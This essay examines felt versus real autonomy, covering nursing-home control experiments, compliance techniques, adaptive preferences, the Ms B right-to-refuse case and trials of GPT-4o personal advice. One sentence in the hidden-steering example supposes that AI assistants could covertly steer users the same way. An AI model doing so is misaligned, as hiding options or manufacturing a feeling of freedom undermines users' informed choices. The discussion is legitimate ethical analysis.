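Some patients feel much more coerced than others in the same legal position. *Coerced addiction treatment* argues that research on addiction has concentrated on legal pressure and neglected clients' experience. For *Perceived Coercion in Mental Hospital Admission* (1995), Charles Lidz and colleagues interviewed American psychiatric patients about how they had come into hospital. Patients felt less coerced when they believed that people had listened to their side, treated them fairly and acted out of concern. Threats and force were associated with stronger feelings of coercion, but persuasion was not.

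Self-determination theorists would expect this, since explaining the reasons and acknowledging a person's feelings are both forms of autonomy support. But nobody assigned patients at random to be heard or ignored. A calm patient is easier to listen to and may also mind admission less. A better test would be to train some admission teams to explain each decision and ask for the patient's view, while other teams carry on as usual under the same detention rules.

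Feeling coerced may affect patients' safety as well as their comfort. Emanuel and colleagues cite a study by Jordan and McNiel (2020), in which patients who saw their hospital stay as coercive were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards. Severity of illness could explain this link, since sicker patients may have felt more coerced. But explaining a decision and hearing the patient's objections takes so little effort that hospitals have good reason to do both without waiting for better evidence.

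A patient who feels less coerced because the doctor heard him out is still unable to leave.

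## Nursing-home experiments on real and felt control

Most nursing-home residents are not under legal compulsion, but staff decide much of what happens in their day. In the 1970s two teams of American psychologists gave residents slightly more say and recorded how they fared. Their experiments bear on the sameness premise, which holds that autonomy support promotes the same thing that respect protects. A resident can feel more in control without having many more decisions to make, and she can have real control that someone else later takes away.

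### A speech and a houseplant

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suggest that many nursing-home residents are frail partly because they have almost nothing to decide, and that this frailty could be reversed. At a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, they picked two floors whose residents seemed similar and randomly decided which floor got which treatment.

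The home's administrator held a meeting on each floor. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they had more influence over their lives than they realised, that they should be deciding how to arrange their rooms and spend their time, and that they should speak up about anything they wanted to change. Each could choose a plant to look after, or decline one. The home was showing a film on two evenings, and they could choose an evening or not go. On the second floor, the administrator said that the staff were responsible for making the home a happy place. A nurse handed each resident a plant, which the nurses would water, and the staff would tell residents later which evening they would see the film.

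Researchers interviewed residents a week before the meetings and three weeks after. In the second interview, 48% on the fourth floor said they were happier, compared with 25% on the second floor. World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives the average scores, which rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. Nurses who did not know the purpose of the study thought that 93% of the fourth-floor residents had improved and 71% of the second-floor residents had got worse. When the researchers invited everyone to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, ten people from the fourth floor and one from the second took part.

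These are large differences for one speech and a plant, but the second-floor residents also heard a speech, which told them, in effect, that other people would take care of things. Since no floor went without a speech, part of the gap may have come from discouraging the second floor rather than encouraging the fourth. The happiness scores also cover only 45 of the 91 participants.

The allocation by floor is a more serious weakness. Langer and Rodin used whole floors so that neighbours would not compare their treatment. This has the same drawback as Bao and Lam's use of whole school classes, since kinder nurses or a livelier lounge on the fourth floor would look like an effect of the treatment. In *Hotels and houseplants*, Hall suggests that fitter people may live higher up because they can manage the stairs. That is only a guess, and the researchers had tried to match the floors, but his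 suggestion that one floor had better staff is harder to dismiss.

### The deaths

Eighteen months later, Rodin and Langer found that nurses still gave the fourth-floor residents better ratings. By then, 7 of 47 residents on that floor (15%) had died, compared with 13 of 44 (30%) on the second floor. The difference in deaths made the study famous, and Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) still reported that the plants and decisions had helped residents live longer.

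But Rodin and Langer had miscalculated. They divided the difference in death rates by its standard error, which measures how much such a difference tends to vary by chance, and reported a result of 3.14. In a short correction a year later they changed it to 1.73, called the finding only marginally significant and asked readers to interpret it more cautiously. The usual threshold is 1.96. The numbers of deaths give about the same answer:

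(13/44 − 7/47) / 0.086 ≈ 1.7

If the treatment did nothing, a difference this large in either direction would turn up about 8% of the time. Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, but a result that narrowly misses significance can't show that, and the study is too small to settle whether the speech saved anyone. The 95% interval runs from about 2 more deaths per 100 residents on the fourth floor to about 31 fewer, and it should be wider still, because it treats the residents as if they had been randomly assigned one by one.

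Few people noticed the correction. The McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* describes criticisms by the clinical psychologist James Coyne, who found that other scholars had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times. Coyne also thinks looking after plants or pets could help residents by changing what they do. Someone who fills a watering can every morning gets up, bends and carries things, so she might do better even if she thought of the plant as a chore the administrator had given her.

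### Visits on request

Richard Schulz (1976) tested the effect of giving retirement-home residents control over visits from students, which they probably valued more than a film night. He randomly assigned about 40 residents to four groups, and students visited three of the groups for about two months. Residents in one group decided when their visitor came and how long the visit lasted. A second group got the same number and length of visits and knew in advance when they would happen, but could not change them. A third group had unannounced visits, and the fourth had no student visits.

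The residents who controlled their visits ended up healthier, happier and more active than those who had unannounced visits or none. But residents who knew the timetable without controlling it did about as well. Since anyone who controls a visit can also predict it, the experiment provides no evidence that control added anything to predictability. With about ten people in a group, though, only a difference of nearly a full standard deviation would have reached significance, so the experiment can't rule out an extra benefit from control.

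Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study and found that the benefits had gone. Residents who had controlled their visits or known the timetable had declined sharply after the students left, while the other two groups had stayed much the same. Losing company can't fully explain the decline, because the residents with unannounced visitors lost it too. Some of the decline may have been a return to normal after an unusually good spell, and the groups were very small. Schulz and Hanusa thought that the residents who declined had come to expect a life they could predict or control, and that the end of the visits had taken this away. The Connecticut residents, by contrast, had heard that they were already responsible for their own lives, which remained true after the researchers left.

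| Residents | What they could decide | How long it lasted | How they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth floor in Connecticut | Their plant and the film night, as well as things other residents could already decide | No planned end | Better after three weeks, and still better in nurses' ratings at 18 months |
| Visits on request | When the student came and for how long | About two months | Better, then a sharp decline |
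| Visits on a known timetable | Nothing about the visits | About two months | Better, then a sharp decline |
| Unannounced visits | Nothing about the visits | About two months | Little benefit and little later change |

The residents in Schulz's study who had the most real control over something important could choose when a visitor came, but not whether the visits would continue. Schulz had good reason to end the study, since he could not run it for ever. A manager concerned with residents' welfare might still conclude that it is kinder not to offer control that the home can't sustain. Respect for residents gives a different reason to care how long control lasts. If the manager can withdraw a resident's say whenever he likes, she has his permission to decide but no authority of her own.

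### How much did the fourth floor really control?

The two Connecticut floors differed very little in what residents could do. Residents on both floors could visit friends and use the lounge, but the administrator described these to the second floor as things the home allowed. The fourth-floor residents gained a choice of plant, the job of watering it and a choice between two film nights, but no power over their medication, their bedtimes or the hiring of the people who washed them.

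If the speech worked, it probably did so by changing how residents saw choices they mostly had already. But this experiment, the most famous on felt control, did not show that the speech increased it. When Langer and Rodin asked residents how much control they felt they had, they found no significantly greater increase on the fourth floor. The answers are hard to interpret because more than a fifth of residents said they didn't understand what the question meant by control.

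The speech also repeatedly told residents what they "should" be deciding, the kind of wording that reduced persistence in the dull-task experiment. A self-determination theorist could say that the residents cared more about what the speech said than how it was worded.

A later study of 28 residents, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, gave half of them a message about personal control along with actual opportunities to exercise it. Because those residents received both, the study can't separate the effect of the opportunities from the effect of the message.

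Laboratory experiments separate real from felt control more clearly. David Glass and Jerome Singer (1972) played people bursts of loud noise and gave some of them a button that would stop it, while asking them not to press it unless they had to. Hardly anybody pressed it, yet the people with a button persisted longer at puzzles afterwards and made fewer mistakes in proofreading. A disconnected button should help just as much, as long as nobody presses it. Perlmuter and Monty claim, from experiments with people and animals, that the illusion of control improves performance in various situations.

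The wire is an extra expense if you care only about performance, but it matters a great deal to the person listening to the noise when she needs the noise to stop.

### "But you are free to refuse"

Telling people that they are free to refuse a request can also make them more likely to agree to it. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual (2000) had someone ask strangers in a French shopping street for bus money. About 10% gave something. When the person asking added that the strangers were free to accept or refuse, nearly half gave something. In 2013, Christopher Carpenter pooled 42 studies of the technique, covering more than 22,000 people. PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* summarises his result as a doubling of the chance that someone says yes. "Do not feel obliged" worked as well as "you are free", and the effect was weaker when the request was not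 made face to face.

The technique may work much less well than this. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and their average was 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.40, which is compatible with no effect and with one almost as large as the overall average. The researchers also estimated that only about 6% of studies like these would be expected to reach significance, barely more than the 5% that chance would produce if the technique had no effect. Pascual, who helped introduce the technique, co-wrote the paper, which makes the result more believable.

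If the technique does work, even slightly, an adviser could make people feel free in order to get them to comply. The passer-by could already refuse, so the extra words gave him no new option, but they may have made him feel less cornered and so less inclined to resist. The woman's husband could say "It's up to you, of course" each time he hands her a blood-pressure tablet, because he has noticed that she takes more of them when he says it. He would gain points on the health-care questionnaire for offering choices.

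Pressure can also raise compliance. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) combined 47 results and found a correlation of 0.26 between guilt and doing what someone asks. Someone who wants only a quick yes could therefore try either method. Self-determination theorists would predict that agreement lasts longer without guilt, but most experiments of this kind, like the request for bus money, end once the person answers, so they don't test this.

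Reminding people that they can refuse is usually fine, because it is true and some people need to hear it. The reminder becomes deceptive if a nurse tells residents that they are free to turn down a sleeping pill and then treats those who do as troublemakers. The husband's case is less clear, because his wife really can refuse. But it counts against him that he tells her so only because it helps him get his way, and would drop the phrase if it made her take fewer tablets.

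### People who have stopped wanting more

Someone can also come to feel free by giving up the wishes that would have made her feel restricted. Philosophers call a preference that a person forms because her options are poor an adaptive preference. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), illustrates it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox doesn't notice his preference changing. A nursing-home resident who once minded having to be in bed by eight may say after two years that she likes an early night.

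Amartya Sen has argued that such adaptation makes contentment a poor measure of how people's lives are going. He cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, a notably deprived group. The widows are unlikely to have been so much healthier. They may have got used to feeling unwell, or they may have thought that complaining to an official was pointless. In either case, a government that relied on these answers would have directed medical care to the widowers and overlooked the widows.

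In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the Kantian philosopher Thomas Hill describes a dependent, deferential wife who is happy to wear the clothes her husband likes, invite the guests he prefers and move house when he wants to. Hill objects that she doesn't understand, or doesn't take seriously, that her own wishes count as much as her husband's, a mistake that her satisfaction can't correct. He doesn't object to her serving her family, which she might do for good reasons.

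Both kinds of case threaten the sameness premise, because felt autonomy can rise while a person's say over her life shrinks or disappears. But outsiders who see this may be tempted to overrule people. Serene Khader (2011) warns against assuming that people in bad conditions have distorted values, since many are making sensible bargains. A resident may accept the early bedtime because she gets on well with the evening nurse and wants to save her arguments for something more important. A manager who decided that she couldn't really mean it and kept her up until ten would also be acting paternalistically.

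### What true endorsement requires

Self-determination theorists can reply that these people are not fully autonomous, since going along with something out of guilt or because it is easier does not count as endorsing it. On this view, true endorsement would survive reflection and full information. The resident's preference for an early night would be her own if she still held it after learning that the home on the next street lets people stay up and thinking it over. Anger at the news would show that her contentment had depended on not knowing about the alternative.

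This is a good reply to the simple cases. The manager doesn't have to know better than she does, because he can tell her about the other home and see what she says. The reply also fits philosophical accounts of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin, who criticised Mill's argument, holds that a person's reflection must be free from manipulation, and John Christman asks whether a person would have resisted the way she acquired a desire if she had been paying attention to it.

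But "full information" could cover only the options and their consequences, or it could also include how other people have influenced her. The difference matters whenever someone has steered her without her knowledge.

### Steering that nobody discovers

Suppose an 84-year-old resident, who has capacity, is thinking of moving to a flat near her sister. The manager believes she will be safer and happier if she stays, and he may well be right. He arranges for her to see the flat at the end of a tiring day, asks her favourite nurse to drop in that evening, and doesn't tell her that a better flat is available downstairs. He also tells her, sincerely, that the decision is hers and that he will help her pack. She stays, thrives and gives him a 7 for every statement on the questionnaire. Neither she nor anyone else ever finds out what he did. Advisers that talk to people every day, including AI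 assistants, could do much the same on a smaller scale.

If she had known, she might have been furious and moved out. In that case, her endorsement fails the stricter version of the test, and a self-determination theorist can say that the manager undermined her autonomy. This agrees with what respect requires. But it gives someone who cares only about her welfare no new reason to object, because her experience is the same as if she had considered the better flat and decided against it. The evidence linking autonomy to wellbeing comes mostly from people's reports of how free or willing they feel, and she would report feeling very free and willing.

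A defender might answer that people can have unmet needs without realising it, which Ryan and Deci compare to lacking vitamin C. But a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, and if the manager's steering harms her in a similar way, researchers could look for the harm. She might choose worse later because she has had less practice with real decisions, or end up with a life that suits her slightly less. Those predictions are reasonable, but they depend on how good the manager's judgment is and how often he steers her. In this case he did it once and got it right. If researchers would find no such harms, the defender has to say that being steered is bad for her in itself. That may be true, but it relies on Mill's view that running one's own life is part of wellbeing, which no experiment can establish.

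Now suppose she would have laughed, said the better flat was still too far from the shops, and stayed anyway. She would still endorse her choice with full information, including information about the manager, so nothing is wrong even under the strict version of the theory. But a Kantian would object that the manager, who didn't know she would have laughed, decided for her which facts she would have when she made up her mind. He also gave her no chance to forgive him, because she never knew what he had done.

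American law protects some of this authority whether or not residents would notice losing it. Under the Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987, as Medicare Interactive explains, residents have the right to make independent personal decisions, to be informed about the choices available, and to send and receive personal mail unopened. If a nurse secretly opened and read a resident's letters, the resident would feel as free as before, but the nurse would have violated her right. Conversely, a resident who has all these rights may feel powerless because nobody has told her about them. The law requires homes to inform residents of their choices partly because residents can do little with authority they don't know they have.

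So the sameness premise is false if it means that felt autonomy and authority over one's own life are the same thing. Making endorsement depend on full information brings the two closer, but they still differ in the case of the resident who would have laughed. A weaker version is more plausible. People who are told the truth, have real options and can count on keeping them will usually feel freer than people who don't, so respecting residents will often support their felt autonomy too. But a manager who aims only at the feeling has less reason to tell the resident about the flat downstairs.

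## A competent patient's refusal of life support

Unlike the nursing home resident, who stayed without knowing that the manager had steered her, Ms B knew exactly what her doctors were refusing to do. She was a patient in an English intensive care unit, and she took the hospital to court over the refusal. The staff liked and respected her, and several of the specialists who gave evidence thought she might come to be glad she was alive. Her case raises the question of whether the hospital would have wronged her even if those specialists had been right.

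### The case

*Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a judgment by Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, describes a 43-year-old social worker who had become head of a department. In February 2001 a malformation of the blood vessels in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. An operation in March allowed her to move her head and speak, but she had hoped for much more, and she asked the doctors to switch the ventilator off. She had less than a 1% chance of breathing without it again.

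In April two of the hospital's psychiatrists found that Ms B had capacity. Staff began preparing to turn off her ventilator, and agreed that she should have three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. A day after assessing her, one psychiatrist changed her mind. The other then changed his, and the hospital cancelled the preparations. While she officially lacked capacity, Ms B agreed to try rehabilitation, but no place was available. On 8 August an independent psychiatrist found that she was not depressed and could make the decision. The hospital accepted this, but she was still on the ventilator when the case came to court seven months later.

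Ms B's doctors could not bring themselves to turn off the ventilator. One felt that she was being asked to kill Ms B, and wanted to offer her anything that might make her want to live. As a compromise, they proposed gradually reducing the number of breaths the ventilator gave over about three weeks, without increasing it again if Ms B could not cope. Ms B refused because she expected this to cause a slow and painful death. Butler-Sloss concluded that the programme seemed designed to help the clinicians and not Ms B in any way.

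The strongest evidence for waiting came from a consultant surgeon in spinal injuries, identified in the judgment as Mr G. He had known several patients who said soon after their injury that they wanted to die, and were later grateful that doctors had ignored their wishes. In his experience, most people came to value their lives once they had left hospital, including most of those who still needed a ventilator. He thought Ms B would need up to two years of rehabilitation and life in the community before she could make an informed decision. But none of the patients in his published study had gone home still dependent on a ventilator, and knowing that several patients were grateful doesn't tell us how many others continued to wish that the doctors had listened.

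Ms B had read a great deal about rehabilitation and agreed that it would improve her life, but not enough. She wanted to recover, which rehabilitation could not offer, and she found it intolerable to think of living as she was. She also feared that if she went to a rehabilitation unit and her views did not change, she would find it extremely difficult to have the ventilator withdrawn.

Butler-Sloss heard Ms B's evidence at the hospital and found that she had had capacity since 8 August, because she could understand, retain and weigh the relevant information. The judge thought Mr G's advice was probably excellent for most patients but could not be a test of capacity. If patients had to experience rehabilitation before they could make a valid decision, nobody could validly refuse it. She ruled that the hospital trust had treated Ms B unlawfully since August and owed her a small sum in damages.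 The doctors did not have to switch off the ventilator themselves, but the trust should have found others who would. Ms B moved to another hospital, where doctors withdrew the ventilation, and she died about a month after the judgment.

### Meeting a need and having the final say

If autonomy is a need, as Ryan and Deci hold, people can weigh it against other needs, or weigh meeting it now against meeting it later. Ms B's need for autonomy was poorly met in intensive care. Mr G thought that wishes like hers came from indignity, frustration and lack of control, and that she had not yet tried the equipment that lets a paralysed person control her surroundings. On this view, his plan would have promoted her autonomy, since two frustrating years might have led to many years of running her own life. If she died, none of her needs could be met any longer. So someone who wanted only to meet Ms B's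 needs, including her need for autonomy, might have had good reason to keep her on the ventilator.

English law gave Ms B a different kind of autonomy, a moral status that settles who decides. Butler-Sloss says that once a patient with capacity has refused a treatment, it is irrelevant that accepting it would be in her best interests. She also says that the court was deciding whether Ms B was competent to make the choice, not whether she should live or die. Neither a year of dependence nor a better wheelchair could change how much of this autonomy Ms B had.

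In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) explains how the same wish can count in two ways. He imagines two men who need a feeding tube and refuse the operation. Bob has had a stroke but understands the risks and benefits. Carl is confused, believes conspiracy theories about his doctor, and has never been competent to make such decisions. A person choosing for Carl should still take his refusal into account, because forcing surgery on him could be traumatic and getting his own way may be part of what is good for him. These considerations could even outweigh all others, so that Carl avoids the operation because he doesn't want it. Groll would then call Carl's will substantially decisive.

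Bob's will should be structurally decisive, meaning that it excludes the question of what is good for him rather than being one consideration in answering it. Suppose his doctor considers everything, gives his wishes great weight, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob gets the result he asked for, but he can reasonably reply that the decision was not hers to make. Ms B could have made the same complaint if her doctors had switched off the ventilator after concluding that doing so would be best for her on balance. Groll counts Bob's doctor as paternalistic even though she does what Bob wants, so his definition is broader than the one used so far.

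Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, makes a similar distinction between autonomy as a benefit and autonomy as a demand. His example is a middle-aged daughter whose parents urge her to eat her broccoli. They have considered how much she values making her own choices and still think she would be better off eating it. Darwall thinks they are almost certainly wrong, but that they fail to respect her even if they are right, because she has the authority to demand that they leave such choices to her. If they ignore the demand, she can hold them to account and they owe her an apology.

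The damages in Ms B's case fit this account well. She asked for only a nominal sum, to recognise that the trust had trespassed on her person, and she didn't have to prove that the extra months had left her worse off. The judge awarded damages while praising the devotion and competence of the people who had cared for her.

### Enoch on non-alienation and sovereignty

Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, assumes that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, a better one. He calls a life autonomous if the person's own values and choices have shaped it to a considerable extent. He distinguishes autonomy as non-alienation, which a person has when her life fits her deep commitments, from autonomy as sovereignty, which she has when she has the final say. The two often go together, because people who have the final say tend to choose what fits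 their values, but a person can have either without the other. For example, a smoker who values her health but lights another cigarette exercises sovereignty while acting against her own commitments.

Non-alienation is close to what self-determination theorists mean by autonomy. However, they ask how people experience their lives, and someone's life might not fit her values even if she doesn't notice. Sovereignty is close to authority over one's own life. The hospital denied Ms B both in the months after August, because it overruled her to maintain a life she could not accept as hers. If Mr G had been right about her, her life might have come to fit her values again, but the hospital would still have spent two years making a decision that belonged to her.

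Enoch also uses the distinction in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, which argues that what someone *would* agree to can sometimes make a moral difference. If Ms B had been unconscious, her doctors could have tried to match her treatment to her values by asking what she would have wanted. It is much harder to see how a prediction that she would agree in 2003 could replace her refusal in 2001, when she was awake and able to answer.

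Elsewhere, Enoch argues that nudging, or gentle steering that leaves every option open, need not violate either kind of autonomy but breaks the link between them. A nudged person may have the final say and end up with a life that fits her values, but her having the final say isn't why it fits them. This could explain some of what was wrong with showing the nursing-home resident a flat at the end of a tiring day. It does less to explain why the manager shouldn't have hidden the better flat, because a person has no real say over an option she doesn't know about.

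### The contingency objection

One of the psychiatrists in Ms B's case, Dr I, told the court that giving immediate priority to her autonomy risked depriving her of benefits in the future. If welfare is all that matters, he had identified a serious reason to keep treating her. Ach (2012), in *Konsequentialismus und Autonomie*, counts it among the standard objections to consequentialism, the view that only results matter morally, that it has no adequate answer to paternalism. Applied to Ms B, the objection runs:

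1. If only welfare matters, it is wrong to treat a competent patient against her will only when doing so has worse results for people's welfare than stopping.
2. Suppose there had been reliable evidence that Ms B would be happier overall if the treatment continued, even after counting her anger and frustration, and that nobody else would be worse off.
3. If only welfare matters, it would then not have been wrong to continue.
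4. But it would still have been wrong, because she had refused.
5. So welfare is not all that matters.

The supposition in step 2 is less far-fetched than it may sound. To take invented numbers, say that two more years on the ventilator would cost Ms B 12 units of happiness, and that if she came to value her life she would gain 60 units afterwards. If she didn't, the doctors would withdraw the ventilator after the two years. Coming round would leave her 48 units better off and not coming round would leave her 12 worse off, so by the formula used for Mill's rule, continuing pays if the chance that she would come round is above

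12 / (12 + 48) = 20%

Mr G thought that most patients changed their minds. The threshold depends on the numbers used, but it will usually be low when a long and happy life is at stake.

Step 4 is harder to defend, since not everyone will share the judgment. A patient can be glad of the years she has had and still think that nobody had the right to force them on her. So doctors may have wronged even those of Mr G's patients who were grateful to have been overruled, odd as that may seem. Step 4 also doesn't require the wrong to outweigh every benefit. A Kantian might think that a very large benefit could justify briefly overruling a patient, but still say that the doctors owed her an apology. The welfarist has to explain what that apology would be for.

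Groll admits there is a gap here. He suggests that it is disrespectful to overrule a competent person partly because one expects her to judge badly. His example is an employer who bans trans fats from the staff canteen for her employees' own good, although they all object. But he leaves open why this would be wrong when the employer is right about their judgment, and says an answer would require an account of what makes autonomy valuable. His later work connects the wrong of paternalism to a competent adult's right to be the only one who acts purely for his own good. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) replies that Groll has misidentified the right involved.

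### The reply that a firm rule does best

A welfarist can accept that an exception might have benefited Ms B and still want the law to forbid it, because hospitals would make too many bad ones. The judgment contains plenty of evidence for this. A psychiatrist reversed her finding that Ms B had capacity within a day of making it. Tom Sensky, a psychiatrist who examined Ms B at the request of a court official, thought the clinicians had started from her decision, which they could not endorse, instead of from whether she was competent. The trust then spent months on proposals that could not have given her what she asked for. These people were skilled and cared about her, so there is little reason to expect better judgment from hospitals in general.

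A firm rule might also help the patients Mr G hoped to help. Ms B said that six months before the hearing she would have tried rehabilitation, but she also feared being unable to leave. Someone who knows she can stop at any time takes less of a risk by starting. If a guaranteed right to refuse persuades more people to try rehabilitation, some of them will change their minds and live.

Groll allows that a patient's authority to refuse treatment might itself be justified by the good it does. A bank clerk hands over a customer's savings without asking whether she will spend them wisely, even if bank accounts exist only because they benefit people. Doctors could likewise honor a refusal without asking whether it benefits the patient. They would not keep reconsidering whether to respect the patient, which answers much of the worry that they would be like a friend who keeps his promises only while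 doing so is beneficial.

A Kantian will accept the rule but reject the welfarist's explanation of it, because that explanation still depends on lawmakers' estimates of what is best for patients. Suppose researchers developed a test to identify patients who would later be glad of treatment, and it was right about 95% of the people it picked. If hospitals applied it honestly and it frightened nobody away from treatment, a welfarist drafting the law would have good reason to add an exception for those patients, and Ms B might have been one of them. The explanation is also indirect, because a firm rule mostly benefits other patients, while the trust had wronged Ms B herself. Since no such test exists, the welfarist can explain why it would be unwise for today's law to let hospitals ignore refusals, but the Kantian also wants to know why Ms B's own refusal mattered.

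### The reply that autonomy is part of wellbeing

Another welfarist reply goes back to Mill and disputes the calculation. If running one's own life is part of a good life, doctors who overrule Ms B harm her even if she never feels it, and 12 units may be far too low. Groll thinks self-determination, as a value and not only as a right, is best understood as part of a person's wellbeing. This view also helps the welfarist account for the apology, since the doctors would have taken something valuable from her even if they had given her more in return.

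The reply is weaker as a guarantee that Ms B's refusal should stand. If being overruled lowers her wellbeing by 30 units, the threshold in the example rises to 50%, and at about that level Mr G's evidence would still favour treatment. A welfarist could say that the harm of being overruled always outweighs any possible benefit, but then no evidence about how patients fare could ever support overruling them. This is very close to the Kantian position, because "wellbeing" would then be just another name for the patient's authority to decide.

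Darwall's argument about the parents raises a further problem, because the parents had already counted their daughter's autonomy as part of her welfare. He also points out that promoting a good can require different actions from respecting a demand. Suppose that if one hospital ignored Ms B's refusal, the scandal would stop two other hospitals from ignoring similar refusals. Someone who wants to maximise autonomy has reason to ignore her refusal, while someone who recognises her demand has reason not to violate it himself, even to prevent two violations by other people.

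A welfarist may accept that conclusion, and many people who care about respect would hesitate too if the scandal would protect 10,000 patients. But the two sides still disagree substantially about what to do, not only about how to describe it.

### The reply that every principle depends on facts

One could also reply that the objection would count against the Kantian view too, since any principle applies only when certain facts hold. The Kantian ban on overruling a patient depends on whether she has capacity. Butler-Sloss was willing to assume that Ms B had lacked capacity between April and August 2001, when the hospital could treat her in her best interests. On that assumption, the Kantian view permits treatment on 7 August and forbids it on 9 August. If this is not a defect, it is hard to see why the welfarist view is defective for permitting treatment when treatment helps.

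The reply is right that the ban is not defective merely because it is contingent. A Kantian has to argue that it should not depend on certain facts. It can depend on whether Ms B was able to make the decision and had made it, since those facts determine whose decision it was, but not on whether she decided well, which she was entitled to judge for herself. Similarly, everybody accepts a minimum voting age, but nobody would accept limiting the right to vote to people who were going to choose the better candidate.

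In practice, facts about a patient's competence are hard to separate from facts about what is good for the patient. Butler-Sloss quotes an earlier judgment by Lord Donaldson that the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity it requires. A doctor who thinks a refusal is disastrous therefore has grounds to look harder for incapacity, and his opinion of what is good for the patient can affect the assessment. English courts had said that a competent patient may refuse treatment for no reason at all. *Comment on Re B*, published in a medical ethics symposium on the case, points out that the court nevertheless inquired into Ms B's reasons in detail, apparently as a condition of finding her competent.

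A Kantian can explain part of this. When a mistake would be fatal, it makes sense to be more certain that the patient can decide. Asking for her reasons is one way to find out whether she can weigh information. But it should be enough that she has weighed it, even if the person asking finds her conclusion dreadful. Butler-Sloss tells doctors not to confuse the question of capacity with the nature of the decision, since a refusal may reflect different values rather than a lack of competence. Ms B was unusually articulate, and a patient who said only "I've had enough" might have found it harder to win.

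A welfarist could ask why capacity matters, if not because people who have it tend to choose better. The Kantian answer is that someone who can't weigh reasons can't have the authority to decide a question that requires weighing them. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much capacity a patient needs, and a different threshold would change which patients have that authority.

### What self-determination theorists can say

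Self-determination theorists could criticise much of the hospital's behaviour. Ms B told the court that she felt the staff were pressurising her, blocking her path and treating her as unreasonable. She would probably have given them low scores for understanding her view and offering options. Her refusal was autonomous by the theory's standards, since it was consistent, well informed and based on what she valued. She had thought through how to reconcile it with her Christian faith, in which the dominant view was that she should wait for God to heal her.

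The theory is much less informative about a kinder hospital that keeps the ventilator on. Suppose the staff acknowledge her anger, explain their reasons, give her as much choice as possible about everything else and find her a place in a good rehabilitation unit. Two years later, she says she is glad to be alive and now understands why they refused her request. In the theory's terms, she may have internalised the hospital's reasons.

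In *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006), Ryan and Deci again define autonomy by endorsement and review research on its benefits. By this definition, the hospital's control over Ms B is a problem while she rejects it, but the definition doesn't settle whether endorsing it later would make up for her earlier lack of endorsement. Their case for autonomy rests on its benefits, so it concerns what Darwall calls autonomy as a benefit, which someone has to weigh. Patrick and Williams go further and would leave the decision with the patient, but the research on benefits can't show that a patient is entitled to decide even when someone else's decision would leave her better off.

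Arvanitis and Kalliris try to close the gap by locating the value of freedom in the experience of autonomy. On their view, the trust was clearly wrong to keep Ms B for months in a life that she rejected on the basis of her own values. It is less clear what their view implies if she would later have embraced that life. They accept some mild interventions that a person would endorse. A ventilator is hardly mild, but they would still have to say whether her judgment in 2001 or in 2003 counts. If her later judgment counts, good enough evidence of what it would be could justify overriding her refusal in 2001. If her judgment in 2001 counts, the hospital must stop treatment even though continuing would give her more years of experienced autonomy, so the value of that experience can't be the reason to stop.

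## Trials of AI assistants that give personal advice

An AI assistant can affect the woman with the blood-pressure tablets only through what it says and how it says it, so its manner matters most if people tend to act on its advice. Recent trials suggest that they do. But most of these trials did not vary how supportive or controlling the assistant was, and the ones that came close to doing so were small or brief.

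### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, in which 2,302 British adults talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The research team was mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

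GPT-4o gave suggestions even when people only wanted to chat about their hobbies, and most of these people said they had taken one up. So part of the 75.6% probably reflects people's general willingness to try things, or to tell researchers they did.

Across the eight groups, Luettgau and colleagues varied whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps or general advice, and whether the model received the participant's personal details. Only the personal details clearly affected how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers did not vary autonomy support. The comparison between concrete and general advice doesn't test it either, because an assistant can present concrete steps as orders or as options. OpenAI released this version of GPT-4o in May 2024, and a newer model might be more persuasive or give better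 advice.

People did not seem more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. A filter replaced any reply that looked harmful before the participant saw it, which made following the advice less risky. Still, the result suggests that designers can't rely on users to discount an assistant's advice about serious matters.

Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, symptoms and satisfaction into a single score. Relative to their starting scores, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower immediately after the conversation than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). If the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as such scores usually do, the trial rules out all but a tiny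 average advantage for personal advice over a chat about hobbies.

Every participant talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. General wellbeing is also a crude measure of how good advice is. Someone who asked how to apologise to her sister may have received excellent help and been no happier three weeks later.

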